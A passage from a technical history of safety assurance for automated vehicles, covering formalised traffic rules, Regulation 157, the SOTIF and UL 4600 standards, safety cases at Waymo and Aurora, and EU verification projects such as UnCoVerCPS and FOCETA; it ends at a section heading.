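A simple formal rule for red lights is that, at every time step, if the light is red and the car has not crossed the line, the car must still be behind the line at the next step. A car cannot obey this rule if the light changes when it is two metres away at full speed. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) describes how to put exceptions into the "if" part of a rule. Adding the condition "and able to stop" would create a loophole, because a driver could accelerate until stopping became impossible. The condition would have to be that the car was able to stop when the light turned red. Writing the rule formally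 exposes such problems, which is useful even if nobody proves anything from it.

Plain temporal logic cannot express how long something may take. *TR2MTL* (2024) therefore uses metric temporal logic, which adds time limits, so that a rule can require a car to restore a safe gap within, say, three seconds of a cut-in. It also describes a way to translate the rules into this logic with a large language model. By then researchers had formalised selected rules by hand for motorways, intersections, overtaking and safe distances, mostly from German law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes an earlier project in which researchers formalised three German overtaking rules, verified them with a theorem prover and monitored an automated vehicle for compliance with one of them.

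Such a monitor can also measure how well a car complies. A car that keeps 40 metres where the rule requires 45 misses it by 5 metres, which is more informative than "violated". When two rules conflict, the software can relax the less important one. (The EU-funded project UnCoVerCPS worked on verifying a car's planned movements while it drives.)

The logic does not define the terms in a rule. Someone still has to define "safe gap" in metres, for example. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* separates translating a rule's structure from making its terms concrete. The RSS formula could define "safe gap", but other terms have no obvious formula.

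Regulation 157 contains both precise and open-ended rules. A car may not change lanes if this would force an approaching vehicle to "unreasonably decelerate". For ordinary lane changes where no more specific traffic rule applies, this means the approaching vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second's travel behind. If the automated car drives at 25 m/s, the other approaches at 35 m/s, and its driver has had a second to see the manoeuvre coming, the gap must be at least 46 metres. The automated car must also make way for emergency vehicles where this is "common practise by other road users", show "anticipatory behaviour", and obey all the country's traffic rules. These three duties have no formula, so an assessor has to judge whether the car meets them.

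### Perception, parameters and traffic flow

Like the emergency braking proof, all of these rules depend on correct perception, so a car that fails to detect a cyclist can follow them and still hit the cyclist. IEEE 2846 explicitly excludes perception and prediction errors from its scope.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that engineers can test perception separately on recorded data, and that using two independent sensing systems greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose each system misses a vehicle once in 30,000 hours. If their errors are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours, and about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough to test each one. The weakest assumption is independence, since heavy rain or an unusual vehicle may confuse both systems at once. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to RSS, cites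 later work on a version that allows for uncertain perception, but that version still needs a reliable estimate of the uncertainty.

Another objection concerns who chooses the numbers. No proof can determine how hard the front car might brake, and assuming harder braking increases safety but requires larger gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree, and argue that regulators should set the values. This at least makes the choice explicit, whereas a neural network that has learned to follow at a certain distance contains a similar choice that nobody has written down.

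Regulators have not always explained their choices, though. In February 2020, a little over four months before the UN finalised Regulation 157, negotiators were still discussing the terms of the cut-in inequality, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020). Mattas and colleagues trace the inequality's 6 m/s² to an assumption about braking ability, and its 0.35 seconds to the time an automated car needs to perceive the danger and build up that braking. Olleja and colleagues point out that the regulation gives no sources for the values in the first driver model, although the Japanese carmakers' association has published some background.

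Large gaps also reduce a road's capacity. If every car in a lane were 4.5 metres long and kept a gap of 62.6 metres at 20 m/s, about 1,070 cars could pass each hour, compared with about 1,620 with a two-second gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that an automated car usually responds faster than a person and can brake more effectively, so it can use values that allow a smaller gap. With the 18.3-metre gap from the table, about 3,150 cars could pass each hour. But that gap requires the car to be able to brake at 6 m/s², which it may not manage on a wet or icy road, so the values would have to change with the weather.

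Mattas and colleagues raise a related concern about rules that dictate how a car drives instead of which collisions it must avoid. They warn that arbitrary rules of this kind could force manufacturers into worse designs and harm both safety and traffic flow. They count RSS among these rules, though regulators could also use it in simulations to decide which collisions are preventable.

### Which rules apply on the road in 2025 and 2026

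The rules of Regulation 157 are the ones most clearly used in deployed cars, because a manufacturer must meet them to get a lane keeping system approved under the regulation. The cut-in inequality is binding, while the two driver models remain guidance. By 2025, 59 parties to the UN agreement on vehicle rules applied the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Using RSS is voluntary. Mobileye designed its own driving system around it, as the 2017 paper describes, but neither IEEE 2846 nor Regulation 157 requires it. Manufacturers must explain their control strategies to the approval authority but may keep the confidential analysis on their own premises for inspection. Outsiders therefore can't tell from an approval whether a car's planning software uses RSS, rules in temporal logic or something else.

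Regulation 157 may also cover fewer cars in future. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a proposal to exempt lane keeping systems already approved under the UN's new regulation on automated driving. A manufacturer using this exemption would no longer have to satisfy Regulation 157's cut-in inequality, and would instead have to convince the authority with a safety case.

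## SOTIF and UL 4600 turn to argued risk, 2019 to 2023

The formulas for safe distances and cut-ins assume that the car has correctly perceived the vehicles around it. Two standards deal with the possibility that it has not. ISO 21448, or SOTIF, came out as a Publicly Available Specification in January 2019 and as an International Standard in June 2022. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, came out in April 2020. Both start from the premise that engineers cannot completely specify what such a car has to recognise, so they require an argument that the remaining risk is low enough.

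### Hazards without a fault

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) covers hazards that remain when every part of a system works as its designers intended. ISO wrote it mainly for emergency braking and for driver assistance in which a human still watches the road. ISO (2022) extended the scope to every level of driving automation, including driverless cars.

The central term is functional insufficiency, which has two forms:

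- An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the engineers wrote down. A car may be unable to handle an uncommon road sign, for example, because nobody included that sign in the specification.
- A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor or the accuracy of a network.

SOTIF treats an incomplete specification as an ordinary source of risk that engineers look for, reduce and may eventually tolerate in part. A formal proof, by contrast, requires them to complete the specification first.

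A functional insufficiency causes a problem only when something in the surroundings activates it. ISO calls this a triggering condition and gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes on a motorway because it misidentifies a road sign as a car. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car.

Harm may require several such failures at once. In another of ISO's examples, a car steers itself on a motorway while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. The driver stops paying attention, one condition prevents the camera from noticing, and another makes the car steer wrongly. The developer has to plan for the driver's inattention because it is foreseeable misuse. Salay and colleagues had wanted ISO 26262 to count such cases as hazards, but ISO covered them in SOTIF instead.

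SOTIF's aim is the absence of unreasonable risk, which ISO defines as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". A theorem prover cannot check a car against that definition. SOTIF also assigns no ASIL to the hazards it covers, so it has no counterpart to the ISO 26262 tables that recommend formal verification at ASIL C and D. Developers can still use a hazard's severity to decide how much testing it needs.

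### Four classes of scenario

SOTIF sorts everything that might happen to a car into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown to the developer | Area 4 | Area 3 |

A scenario is a sequence of events on the road, such as a child running out from behind a parked van at dusk. It belongs to Area 1 if the developer has tested it and the car brakes in time, to Area 2 if the car is known to brake too late, and to Area 3 if the car would brake too late but nobody has thought to test it.

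Engineers shrink Area 2 by improving the system or restricting its use, for example by adding a different kind of sensor, limiting how hard the car may brake, or returning control to the driver in a snowstorm. They shrink Area 3 by searching for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about. Each one they find moves into Area 2, where they can work on it. ISO describes the areas as a mental model. Nobody can measure Area 3 directly, and the 2019 text only requires developers to reduce it as far as an acceptable level of effort allows.

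Some of the examples show how easily a sensible design can fail. A heavy woollen coat can interfere with an ultrasonic sensor. Some towns paint a picture of a running child on the road to slow drivers down, and a vision system may classify it as a real child. A network may correctly detect a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, but the software then rejects the detection because the person is moving faster than pedestrians are expected to.

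The skateboarder example shows the risk of relying on partial specifications. A maximum speed for pedestrians is the same kind of rule as Salay and Czarnecki's earlier proposal that a monitor reject any "pedestrian" more than eight feet tall. The speed rule is exact, easy to verify and true of nearly everyone on foot. Engineers could prove that the software applies it correctly, and the car would still ignore the skateboarder. ISO's remedy is a second braking system with independent sensing.

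Formal methods could nevertheless help reduce Area 3, because a proof covers even cases that nobody has tried. The haze proofs by Paterson and colleagues, for instance, exposed a failure that testing had missed. But somebody first had to think of haze and write a formula for it, because a proof covers only the kinds of disturbance that somebody has described.

### The drink can and the release decision

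The 2019 edition of SOTIF includes a worked example about a radar-based emergency brake that may react to drink cans, manhole covers and tunnels. The drink can had already appeared in Spanfelner and colleagues' 2012 paper.

The engineers in the example limit how long or how hard the system may brake, so that a mistake does less damage. They then test the known triggers on a track, in simulation or on long drives. By the end, they have solved every known problem except that the system still brakes for a moving can. They assume that a moving can in front of the car is very rare and accept the risk.

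SOTIF allows a developer to sell a car with a known error if the argument about its likelihood and consequences is good enough, which would be hard to justify for software under ISO 26262. ISO accepts a trigger only if the probability of a hazardous event is below a target and no particular situation is systematically dangerous. Without the second condition, a developer could meet the target on average across the fleet even if one bridge made the same commuter's car brake hard every morning.

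Before release, a review considers four questions:

1. Did the validation cover all the specified uses and the identified triggers?
2. Can the car reach a state without unreasonable risk when it has to?
3. Did the engineers test enough, and did they observe no unintended behaviour that could lead to a hazard?
4. If they did observe some, is there evidence that the risk is still not unreasonable?

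If the answers to the first three questions are yes, the review can recommend acceptance. If only the third answer is no, it can recommend conditional acceptance, and the developer must show by a set date that the risk is not unreasonable. Otherwise, it recommends rejection. Under these rules, a brake that reacts to moving cans seems to qualify only for conditional acceptance, although the worked example simply calls its remaining risk acceptable.

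The questions give a reviewer a clear structure but leave the developer to make the difficult judgement of what counts as "enough". Only the stated objectives of the 2019 document are binding, and its methods, tables and examples are for information. A company can claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it has achieved them.

### How far a car has to drive

The argument about Area 3 is mainly statistical. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) summarises the 2022 edition as requiring explicit evaluation of known scenarios and statistical testing for unknown ones. The 2019 edition includes a formula for how much testing is needed.

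Suppose that dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of driving *T* hours without one is:

*P(no failure) = e^(−λT)*

If the car has driven *T* hours without a failure, engineers can ask which failure rates would make such a clean record unlikely. A rate that gives the record only a 5% chance satisfies *e^(−λT)* = 0.05, so *λT* = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore:

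*λ ≈ 3/T*

To show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once in 10 million hours, engineers need about 30 million hours of driving without a failure. If the car's true failure rate were any higher, it would have less than a 5% chance of getting through the test. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would take almost three and a half years to complete those hours.

In the general form of the formula, with *α* for the level of confidence, the necessary time is −ln(1 − *α*)/*λ*. (ISO prints the conclusion the wrong way round, as a failure rate "greater than or equal to" the target.) For a target of one failure in 10 million hours, the results are:

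| Confidence | Failures during the test | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0 | 10 million |
| 95% | 0 | 30 million |
| 99% | 0 | 46 million |
| 95% | 1 | 47 million |

The last row shows how much an early failure can lengthen the test. If the car fails in the first week, nearly all of the 47 million hours remain, more than the 30 million originally planned. ISO warns developers about this effect. If the engineers correct the fault, they change the software, so the earlier hours no longer count in full.

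Measuring the rate of fatal accidents requires similarly long tests. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers in the United States. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. In 2018 Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, two American specialists in autonomous vehicle safety, argued that testing whole vehicles could not by itself provide enough confidence to deploy them, as *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) recounts.

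Developers can reduce the burden in several ways, but each needs its own argument. They can count simulated kilometres if they can show the simulation resembles the road closely enough, or reuse results from an earlier model if the two systems are similar. They can also measure a more frequent event. ISO illustrates this with needless emergency braking, which leads to a collision only if another car is following closely and its driver reacts too late.

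This example uses invented figures to illustrate ISO's method. Suppose a country has 10 million cars that each drive 12,000 km a year, and 60,000 rear-end collisions a year, or one for every 2 million km. If one in ten needless braking events ends in a collision in simulation, a car that brakes needlessly once in 200,000 km will cause one collision in 2 million km. The engineers then need to test for needless braking, which is ten times as frequent as the collisions it causes.

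The example is less cautious than it looks. It sets the target at the existing rate of rear-end collisions, so without a further margin the new system could cause as many of these collisions as already happen. ISO provides a safety factor to add that margin but doesn't set its value. Driving 200,000 km without needless braking gives only 63% confidence that the target has been met, and 95% confidence would take 600,000 km. ISO considers 200,000 km sufficient if the model of the collisions is conservative enough, which also has to be argued.

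The formula also assumes that the test drives resemble ordinary driving. ISO suggests telling test drivers that they are evaluating the sound system, so that they drive as they normally would. But engineers look for unusual conditions when they want to find unknown hazards, and for this ISO suggests Las Vegas at night for its many lights, rush hour in Seoul, and the spray behind a snowplough. Difficult routes are more likely to reveal a fault, but a failure rate measured on them is not the rate on an average journey. A developer therefore needs both kinds of driving, and only results from ordinary driving can go into the formula without correction.

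*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of research on generating test scenarios, notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but does not set numerical limits on the number or probability of remaining hazardous scenarios. The developer has to derive these targets from accident statistics or comparable systems. One permitted principle is that a new system should be at least as good overall as existing ones, so one danger may increase if others decrease enough to compensate.

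### What SOTIF includes on learning and proof

The 2019 edition deals with machine learning in a two-page annex, Annex G, on training done before the car is sold. In the process it describes, engineers collect data from test tracks, simulation and ordinary roads. People label the cars, road edges and other features, and somebody checks the labels. A training program then sets the network's weights, and the engineers measure its errors on the training data.

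Good results at this stage may be misleading, because the network may have learned a coincidence. If every emergency vehicle in the training images appears in daylight, for instance, the network may not recognise one at night. ISO therefore describes a second test on images collected and labelled separately. It also recommends examining the whole process for sources of bias, including the choice of drivers, routes and labels.

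In practice, the labelled images take the place of the missing specification, although Salay and colleagues had warned that a training set cannot do this. The labels define the right answer for each image in the collection, and a pass mark sets how often the network may be wrong. A second, independent set makes the test more reliable, but it still doesn't cover images outside the collection.

The 2022 edition replaced Annex G with section D.2, "Implications for machine learning", which, like the annex, is only informative. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, a presentation to a United Nations telecommunications body, listed D.2 as one of three car-industry texts on the safety of AI. The other two, ISO/PAS 8800 and an annex of ISO/TS 5083, were still drafts. In ISO's 2021 draft of SOTIF, the section on machine learning took up about six pages and examples of how to structure a safety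 argument about nineteen. The 2022 edition cites research on measuring a network's uncertainty and on detecting networks that reach the right answer for the wrong reason.

Formal methods barely appear in this part of the history. The 2019 edition of SOTIF has six tables of methods for planning and carrying out verification and validation, none of which lists formal verification. Even the table for decision algorithms, where a proof would be most feasible, lists only tests and a check on architectural properties such as independence. The closest entry elsewhere is an "analysis of algorithms and their decision paths". Developers may substitute an equivalent method, so the edition allows a proof but does not encourage it.

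The 2022 edition comes closer to formal methods in its treatment of driving policy, which ISO defines as the strategy and rules for acceptable actions by the vehicle. The annexes give guidance on specifying this policy, and the bibliography lists the paper in which Mobileye introduced RSS. But listing the paper does not make RSS a requirement. The main clause headings do not mention formal methods, and neither do the annex headings in the 2021 draft.

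ISO 26262 still recommends formal verification for faults in the code. ISO marked the 2022 edition of SOTIF for revision in October 2025, according to its catalogue entry, and the new edition had reached working draft by July 2026.

### Claims and prompts in UL 4600

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, which UL developed with Edge Case Research, the company Koopman and Wagner had founded. The standard covers self-driving cars as well as autonomous machines for mining and farming. New editions followed in 2022 and 2023, and the 2023 edition added material for heavy lorries. Under what UL calls a claim-based approach, the standard prescribes topics that a safety case must address, and the developer provides the claims, arguments and evidence.

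For the emergency brake, a developer might claim that the car detects pedestrians well enough in its operational design domain. UL 4600 supplies prompts, which are lists of matters the argument has to consider, such as people in unusual clothing or sensors covered in dirt. The prompts have four grades:

| Grade | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | address the matter in every safety case |
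| Required | address it unless it cannot apply to this kind of vehicle |
| Highly recommended | address it or explain why not |
| Recommended | consider it as optional good practice |

Unlike ISO 26262, which grades methods, UL 4600 grades the questions that a safety case must answer. A developer can answer a mandatory question with either a proof or test results and still comply.

The machine learning part of the autonomy chapter calls for arguments that the training data are suitable, that the network's design and testing are adequate, and that the network copes with variation in its inputs. Changes to a network after release also need an argument. This approach leaves the assessor to decide whether the chosen technique is good enough, as does the advice of Salay and colleagues to state a technique's purpose.

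UL's description of the standard names testing, tool qualification and the validation of autonomy among its topics, but not formal methods, though these can serve as evidence. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) shows where a proof can be most useful. Engineers normally divide a safety requirement for the whole vehicle into requirements for its components, and reviewers then have to judge whether meeting the component requirements is enough to meet the original one. The paper replaces this judgement with a proof that the vehicle meets its formal requirement if every component meets its own.

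In the emergency brake's safety case, such a proof would connect the claim about the car to the claims about the sensor, the program and the brakes. It would give the people who test the network an exact requirement for the sensor, but it would not show that the sensor detects pedestrians.

The method divides the requirement among components, and a network that steers directly from camera images has no such components. *Testing Between the Test Cases* reports that formal verification of these networks under the disturbances they meet on the road is still largely unexplored. It attributes this more to the difficulty of describing the disturbances than to the speed of the tools.

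### Checking the argument after release

A safety case can become false when traffic changes, or turn out to have been false from the start. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. If a developer claims in the safety case that the car comes too close to a cyclist less than once in 100,000 km, the developer counts these events on the road. If they happen more often than claimed, the claim is false, and the developer has to correct the car or the argument even if nobody has been hurt.

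A runtime monitor protects one car at one moment, while an indicator collects evidence about the whole fleet. Either can check a formal rule. RSS, for example, could define "too close". In a related change, the 2022 edition of SOTIF added a clause on the period after the car goes into use, with a procedure for evaluating and resolving problems that appear then.

Indicators work best for events that happen fairly often. Data from a fleet that drives 10 million km a month will soon show whether its cars come too close to cyclists once in 100,000 km or once in 50,000 km, but not whether the rate has changed for a type of accident that happens once in a billion km. For rare accidents, developers have to measure a more frequent event that they believe precedes them, and that belief is a further claim in the safety case.

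UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment. The assessor may work for the same company if the company can show that the assessor is sufficiently independent. The assessor checks whether the safety case covers the prescribed topics and whether its evidence supports the claims, but does not certify that the vehicle is safe.

### A persuasive argument can be wrong

In 2006 a Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" and looked for evidence to confirm this.

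Critics say safety cases have a general weakness, because a developer who has to argue that a car is safe has little reason to look for evidence that it isn't. Formal proof is less exposed to this problem, since a model checker reports any counterexample it finds, even one that undermines the developer's argument. But the choice of what to prove is as open to wishful thinking as any other part of the argument.

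UL 4600 can also be criticised for specifying what developers should argue but not how to argue it well. UL states that the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. Two companies could therefore follow it with very different ideas of what is safe enough. British defence projects had a similar problem under the goal-based Defence Standard 00-56.

Koopman defends this approach by arguing that nobody yet knows which methods are sufficient for self-driving cars, so a standard that prescribed them would soon be obsolete or wrong. The prompts, which include good practices and known pitfalls, are meant only to keep developers from overlooking hazards that others have already encountered. Independent assessors should catch weak arguments, and the indicators should reveal false claims that the assessors miss.

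This is a good answer to the charge that developers can leave out inconvenient subjects, because an assessor can see when a mandatory topic is missing. It is a weaker answer to concerns about the quality of the evidence. A developer can address every prompt with data that are too few or too easy, and the standard sets no numerical threshold to settle the resulting disagreement. The indicators may settle it later, but only after the car has been driving among people who never agreed to take part in the test.

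### Safety cases at Waymo and Aurora

Developers of driverless vehicles now use safety cases to decide when to release a product. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, published its approach in 2023 and its criteria for approving new software in 2025. Its engineers treat each approval as an assessment of that version's remaining risk. This fits SOTIF's idea of a release decision, except that Waymo has to repeat the decision every time it changes the software.

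Waymo also has far more driving data than developers had when SOTIF first appeared. By July 2025 its cars had driven 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is enough to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers, because injuries are much more frequent than deaths. But the cars drove those miles after release and with many versions of the software, so the data can support the case for the next version only if Waymo can argue that the new version is at least as safe as the earlier ones.

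Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, has published the structure of its safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles drive proficiently, respond safely to faults, improve continuously, withstand foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and come from a trustworthy organisation. A proof could support parts of the claims about driving proficiently and responding to faults. The claim about trustworthiness is about management and training, which formal methods do not address.

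The public can read this structure but not most of the evidence supporting it, though research projects can be more open. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for a network that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake, and its developers also released the software. They kept the task manageable by running the brake only in a simulator and under a small set of conditions. Their design includes a safety cage that rejects unfamiliar images, like the one Borg and colleagues had planned.

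In spring 2025 Aurora announced it had completed the safety case for its route between Dallas and Houston, and it began to carry freight there with nobody in the cab. A few weeks later it put an observer back in the driver's seat. Paccar, which makes the lorries, had asked for one because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora said the observer was not necessary for safety.

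## What EU-funded research promised and delivered, 2015 to 2026

SOTIF and UL 4600 call for evidence but largely let developers decide how strong it must be. While committees were writing these standards, the European Union paid universities and companies to look for stronger evidence than test drives can provide. The funded projects promised formal guarantees for automated cars, but much of what they delivered was testing and monitoring.

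### Checking each plan before driving it

The UnCoVerCPS project ran from January 2015 to December 2018. *Unifying Control and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Althoff, 2016) lists ten partners and funding of €4.9 million. The Technical University of Munich coordinated the project, and the partners included Bosch and the German aerospace centre DLR. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the aim was to verify each action of an automated car before it was carried out, "guaranteeing safety of the passengers".

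In online verification, software in the car checks a plan against the current traffic situation, since nobody can list every situation in advance. Althoff and Dolan had already demonstrated this in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University, as reported in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014). *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020), a dissertation that Althoff supervised, later described the method in detail. BMW, an EU project other than UnCoVerCPS and a German programme were among its funders, so its results show what the method can do more than what the UnCoVerCPS grant achieved.

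The software first calculates where other road users could go. Suppose a car ahead is driving at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After one second it will have moved between 6 and 11.5 metres. After two seconds it may have stopped at 6.25 metres or travelled as far as 26. The positions and speeds it could have at a given moment are its reachable set. The software uses simplified models of motion that can make a set too large but never too small. A plan that avoids all the sets therefore avoids every movement the models allow.

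If the sets included every physically possible movement, they would be too large to be useful, because an oncoming car can always swerve across the road. Pek therefore leaves out movements that break certain traffic rules. The resulting guarantee, "legal safety", is that the automated car causes no accident as long as everyone else obeys those rules.

The software then repeats these steps several times a second:

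1. The car's ordinary planner, which may use machine learning, proposes a path.
2. The software looks for a fallback manoeuvre that branches off from the path, avoids all the reachable sets and ends in a state where the car can remain safe, for example at a standstill in its lane.
3. If it finds one, the car may follow the proposed path as far as the branching point.
4. If it finds none, the car carries out the fallback from the previous round.

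The old fallback is still safe in step 4 because it allowed for everything other road users could legally have done in the meantime. If the car has a proven fallback when it sets off, it will always have one. The planner itself needs no proof, so engineers can retrain it without repeating the proof.

Pek describes earlier methods as too slow for planners that revise their path every 50 milliseconds. In the dissertation's tests on city traffic, predicting other road users' movements took 20 milliseconds on average, and planning a fallback took 16.

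### Foam obstacles and Munich traffic

In August 2018, Pek ran 127 tests with a BMW on a fenced track. The car's sensors detected foam cars and pedestrians, but all moving traffic was simulated for safety. Some tests used a deliberately bad planner that moved the car at random. In one, the planner accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam car. The software let the BMW continue until the last moment it could still brake safely, then stopped it directly in front of the foam car.

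Pek also applied the software to recorded traffic from the Munich area. In one recording, a pedestrian looking at a phone walks into the road. Pek's rules forbid pedestrians to cross in front of a passing car, so the prediction would normally have excluded this movement. For the test, Pek removed the rule for this pedestrian, and the simulated car slowed down in time. On a real road, another program would have to recognise that the pedestrian might break the rule, and the proof does not cover that program.

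Software that allows for so many possibilities might also intervene too often. To measure this, a person drove a 17-kilometre route four times in commuter traffic, and Pek analysed the drive with the most interventions. In 21 minutes the software made 6,157 checks and found no new fallback in 101 of them, or 1.64%. The causes were:

| Cause | Failed checks | Intervention justified |
|---|---|---|
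| Driver too close to the car in front | 26 | yes |
| Too much uncertainty in the sensor data | 18 | yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | no |
| Error in the program that calculates the fallback | 14 | no |
| Another car leaving the mapped area | 7 | no |

The 1.64% figure represents 101 failures in 21 minutes, or almost five a minute. Some had the same cause, such as the seven that occurred when a single car turned into a parking area. A third of the failures happened because the software did not yet include right-of-way rules, so a more complete formal specification would have reduced the car's excessive caution.

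In a driving simulator, 31 people rated adaptive cruise control with and without the safety software. In all five scenarios, the version with the software scored at least as well on average for comfort and for feeling safe. The comparison was uneven because only the version with the software received information about cars cutting in.

The proof applies to a mathematical model of the car, and the real car sometimes departed from that model. During the track tests, the car's position differed from the planned one by up to 2.25 metres, slightly more than its width. The code that performs the calculations had not been verified either. Pek proposes verifying it with formal methods, as a step towards ASIL D. Verifying this code is much easier than verifying a neural network, because it has only a few thousand lines and a precise specification.

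The guarantee does not cover perception. In an interview with Tech Briefs, Pek, Althoff and their colleague Stefanie Manzinger said that their software deals with motion planning, and that a safe car also depends on perception and control.

### What industry took from UnCoVerCPS

A proof about a model is only useful if the real vehicle behaves like the model. UnCoVerCPS developed conformance testing to check this. Engineers record the vehicle's movements and compare them with the set of movements the model predicts. If a recorded movement falls outside the set, they have to allow for more uncertainty in the model. The project applied such tests to vehicles from DLR and the Spanish research centre Tecnalia, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*. The tests make the proof more credible, but the evidence that the vehicle matches the model still comes from a limited number of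 them.

The project produced 123 conference papers and 26 journal articles, according to *Final Report on Dissemination and Exploitation* (Althoff, Pérez and colleagues, 2019). It also released improved versions of CORA and SpaceEx, two free programs for calculating reachable sets. Its industrial results were more modest than its academic output. The project dropped its wind turbine case after a review, and General Electric left at the end of 2017 when the company closed its research centre near Munich.

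Bosch had estimated that the project's tools could save it at least €15 million. It assumed that developing control units cost about €1 billion, that the tools would suit 5% of the software functions, and that they would cut the development cost of those functions by 30%. It expected preliminary development to take two to four years, and putting the method into a production car to take about two more.

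By January 2019, Bosch was using reachable sets in a research project that generated tests for its motorway driving software. The sets describe what other vehicles might do, which gives engineers a specification to test the planner against. Such testing uses the same mathematics as online verification but does not prove each manoeuvre safe while the car is driving.

Bosch had also approached TÜV Süd, the testing company, for a letter or certificate supporting the method. TÜV Süd responded positively, and the talks were continuing when the project ended. Another partner, the British company R.U. Robots, looked at a draft ISO standard on people and robots working together. The draft mainly dealt with how hard a robot may hit a person, while UnCoVerCPS aimed to prevent any contact. The company therefore expected to rely on general standards for safety software. Under those standards, the software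 for even a mathematically proven method would have to be developed to SIL 2, because the program or the hardware running it could still fail.

### FOCETA turns to learned components

FOCETA, short for Foundations for Continuous Engineering of Trustworthy Autonomy, dealt directly with neural components. The three-year project ended in October 2023 with a final review in Grenoble. fortiss' *Continuous engineering for a new generation of intelligent technologies* lists the car supplier DENSO, Siemens, Intel and universities in Grenoble, Graz and Liverpool among the project's partners.

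The grant description on CORDIS promised to adapt verification techniques from conventional engineering to learned components. A related programme at Verimag, a laboratory in Grenoble, was more ambitious. Verimag's *FETLAS* proposed formal verification methods that would "break the scalability barrier", for example by calculating upper and lower bounds on a network's behaviour and gradually tightening them.

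CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* is FOCETA's final report. Set beside the grant, it shows how the project carried out its three main aims:

| Aim in the grant | Main results in the final report |
|---|---|
| Combine learned and conventional components so that engineers can change one without checking everything again | two design processes, shared simulation, models that mix both kinds of component |
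| Adapt verification techniques to learned components | coverage-guided testing, equivalence checking, fault injection, tests guided by explanations of the network's answers |
| Generate software that enforces safety and also performs well | runtime monitors and shields |

Most of the methods in the middle row are tests, although the report describes them as ways to "rigorously verify" image-processing networks. Coverage-guided testing searches for inputs that exercise parts of a network's behaviour that earlier tests missed. Fault injection is a kind of test that ISO 26262 already recommends for ordinary software. Equivalence checking checks whether two networks give the same outputs and can involve a proof, but equivalent networks may make the same mistake, such as failing to detect a cyclist.

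FOCETA also developed a specification language for systems with learned components. According to its final report, formal specifications make requirements precise during design. During implementation, engineers use them for verification and to decide whether a test has passed, and monitors use them during operation to detect violations. Of these uses, only verification could require a proof that a network meets its specification.

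### A parking garage in a simulator

FOCETA's main driving example was automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at the entrance and the car parks itself. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes the system that DENSO built with the other partners. The safety goal was that the car must not collide with a pedestrian while the car is moving.

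Parking makes this goal easier to meet. The operational design domain limits the car to 2.8 m/s, about 10 km/h, and excludes lanes with snow or ice. At that speed, full braking at 7 m/s² stops the car in 2.8²/(2 × 7) = 0.56 metres, not counting the distance it travels while reacting. A car on a motorway cannot reach a safe state as quickly.

One neural network detected objects in the camera images, and another learned component steered the car along its planned path. An emergency brake used these detections, but the path planner received the obstacles' true positions from the simulator, so the tests did not show how detection errors would affect the planner.

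For the detector, Esen and Liao present SafeOD, a method to "formally verify" its safety. SafeOD compares the box the network draws around a pedestrian with the correct box and checks how much of the correct one it covers. It also compares distances. An invented example shows how this differs from ordinary accuracy. Suppose the correct box contains 100 small squares:

| Detector's box | Usual overlap score | Share of pedestrian covered |
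|---|---|---|
| covers 80 of the squares and nothing else | 80/100 = 0.80 | 80% |
| covers all 100 squares and 30 others | 100/130 = 0.77 | 100% |

The first box scores better on the ordinary measure, but the second is safer because no part of the pedestrian lies outside it. Training the network with the new measure reduced the number of unsafe detections and kept the number of accurate ones about the same.

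The requirement behind SafeOD is formal, but the developers measured how well the network met it on labelled images, which is testing by the usual definition. SafeOD is still useful because it precisely defines one kind of dangerous detection error. It cannot show how the network will respond to a pedestrian who looks unlike those in the images.

### How a monitor checks a rule

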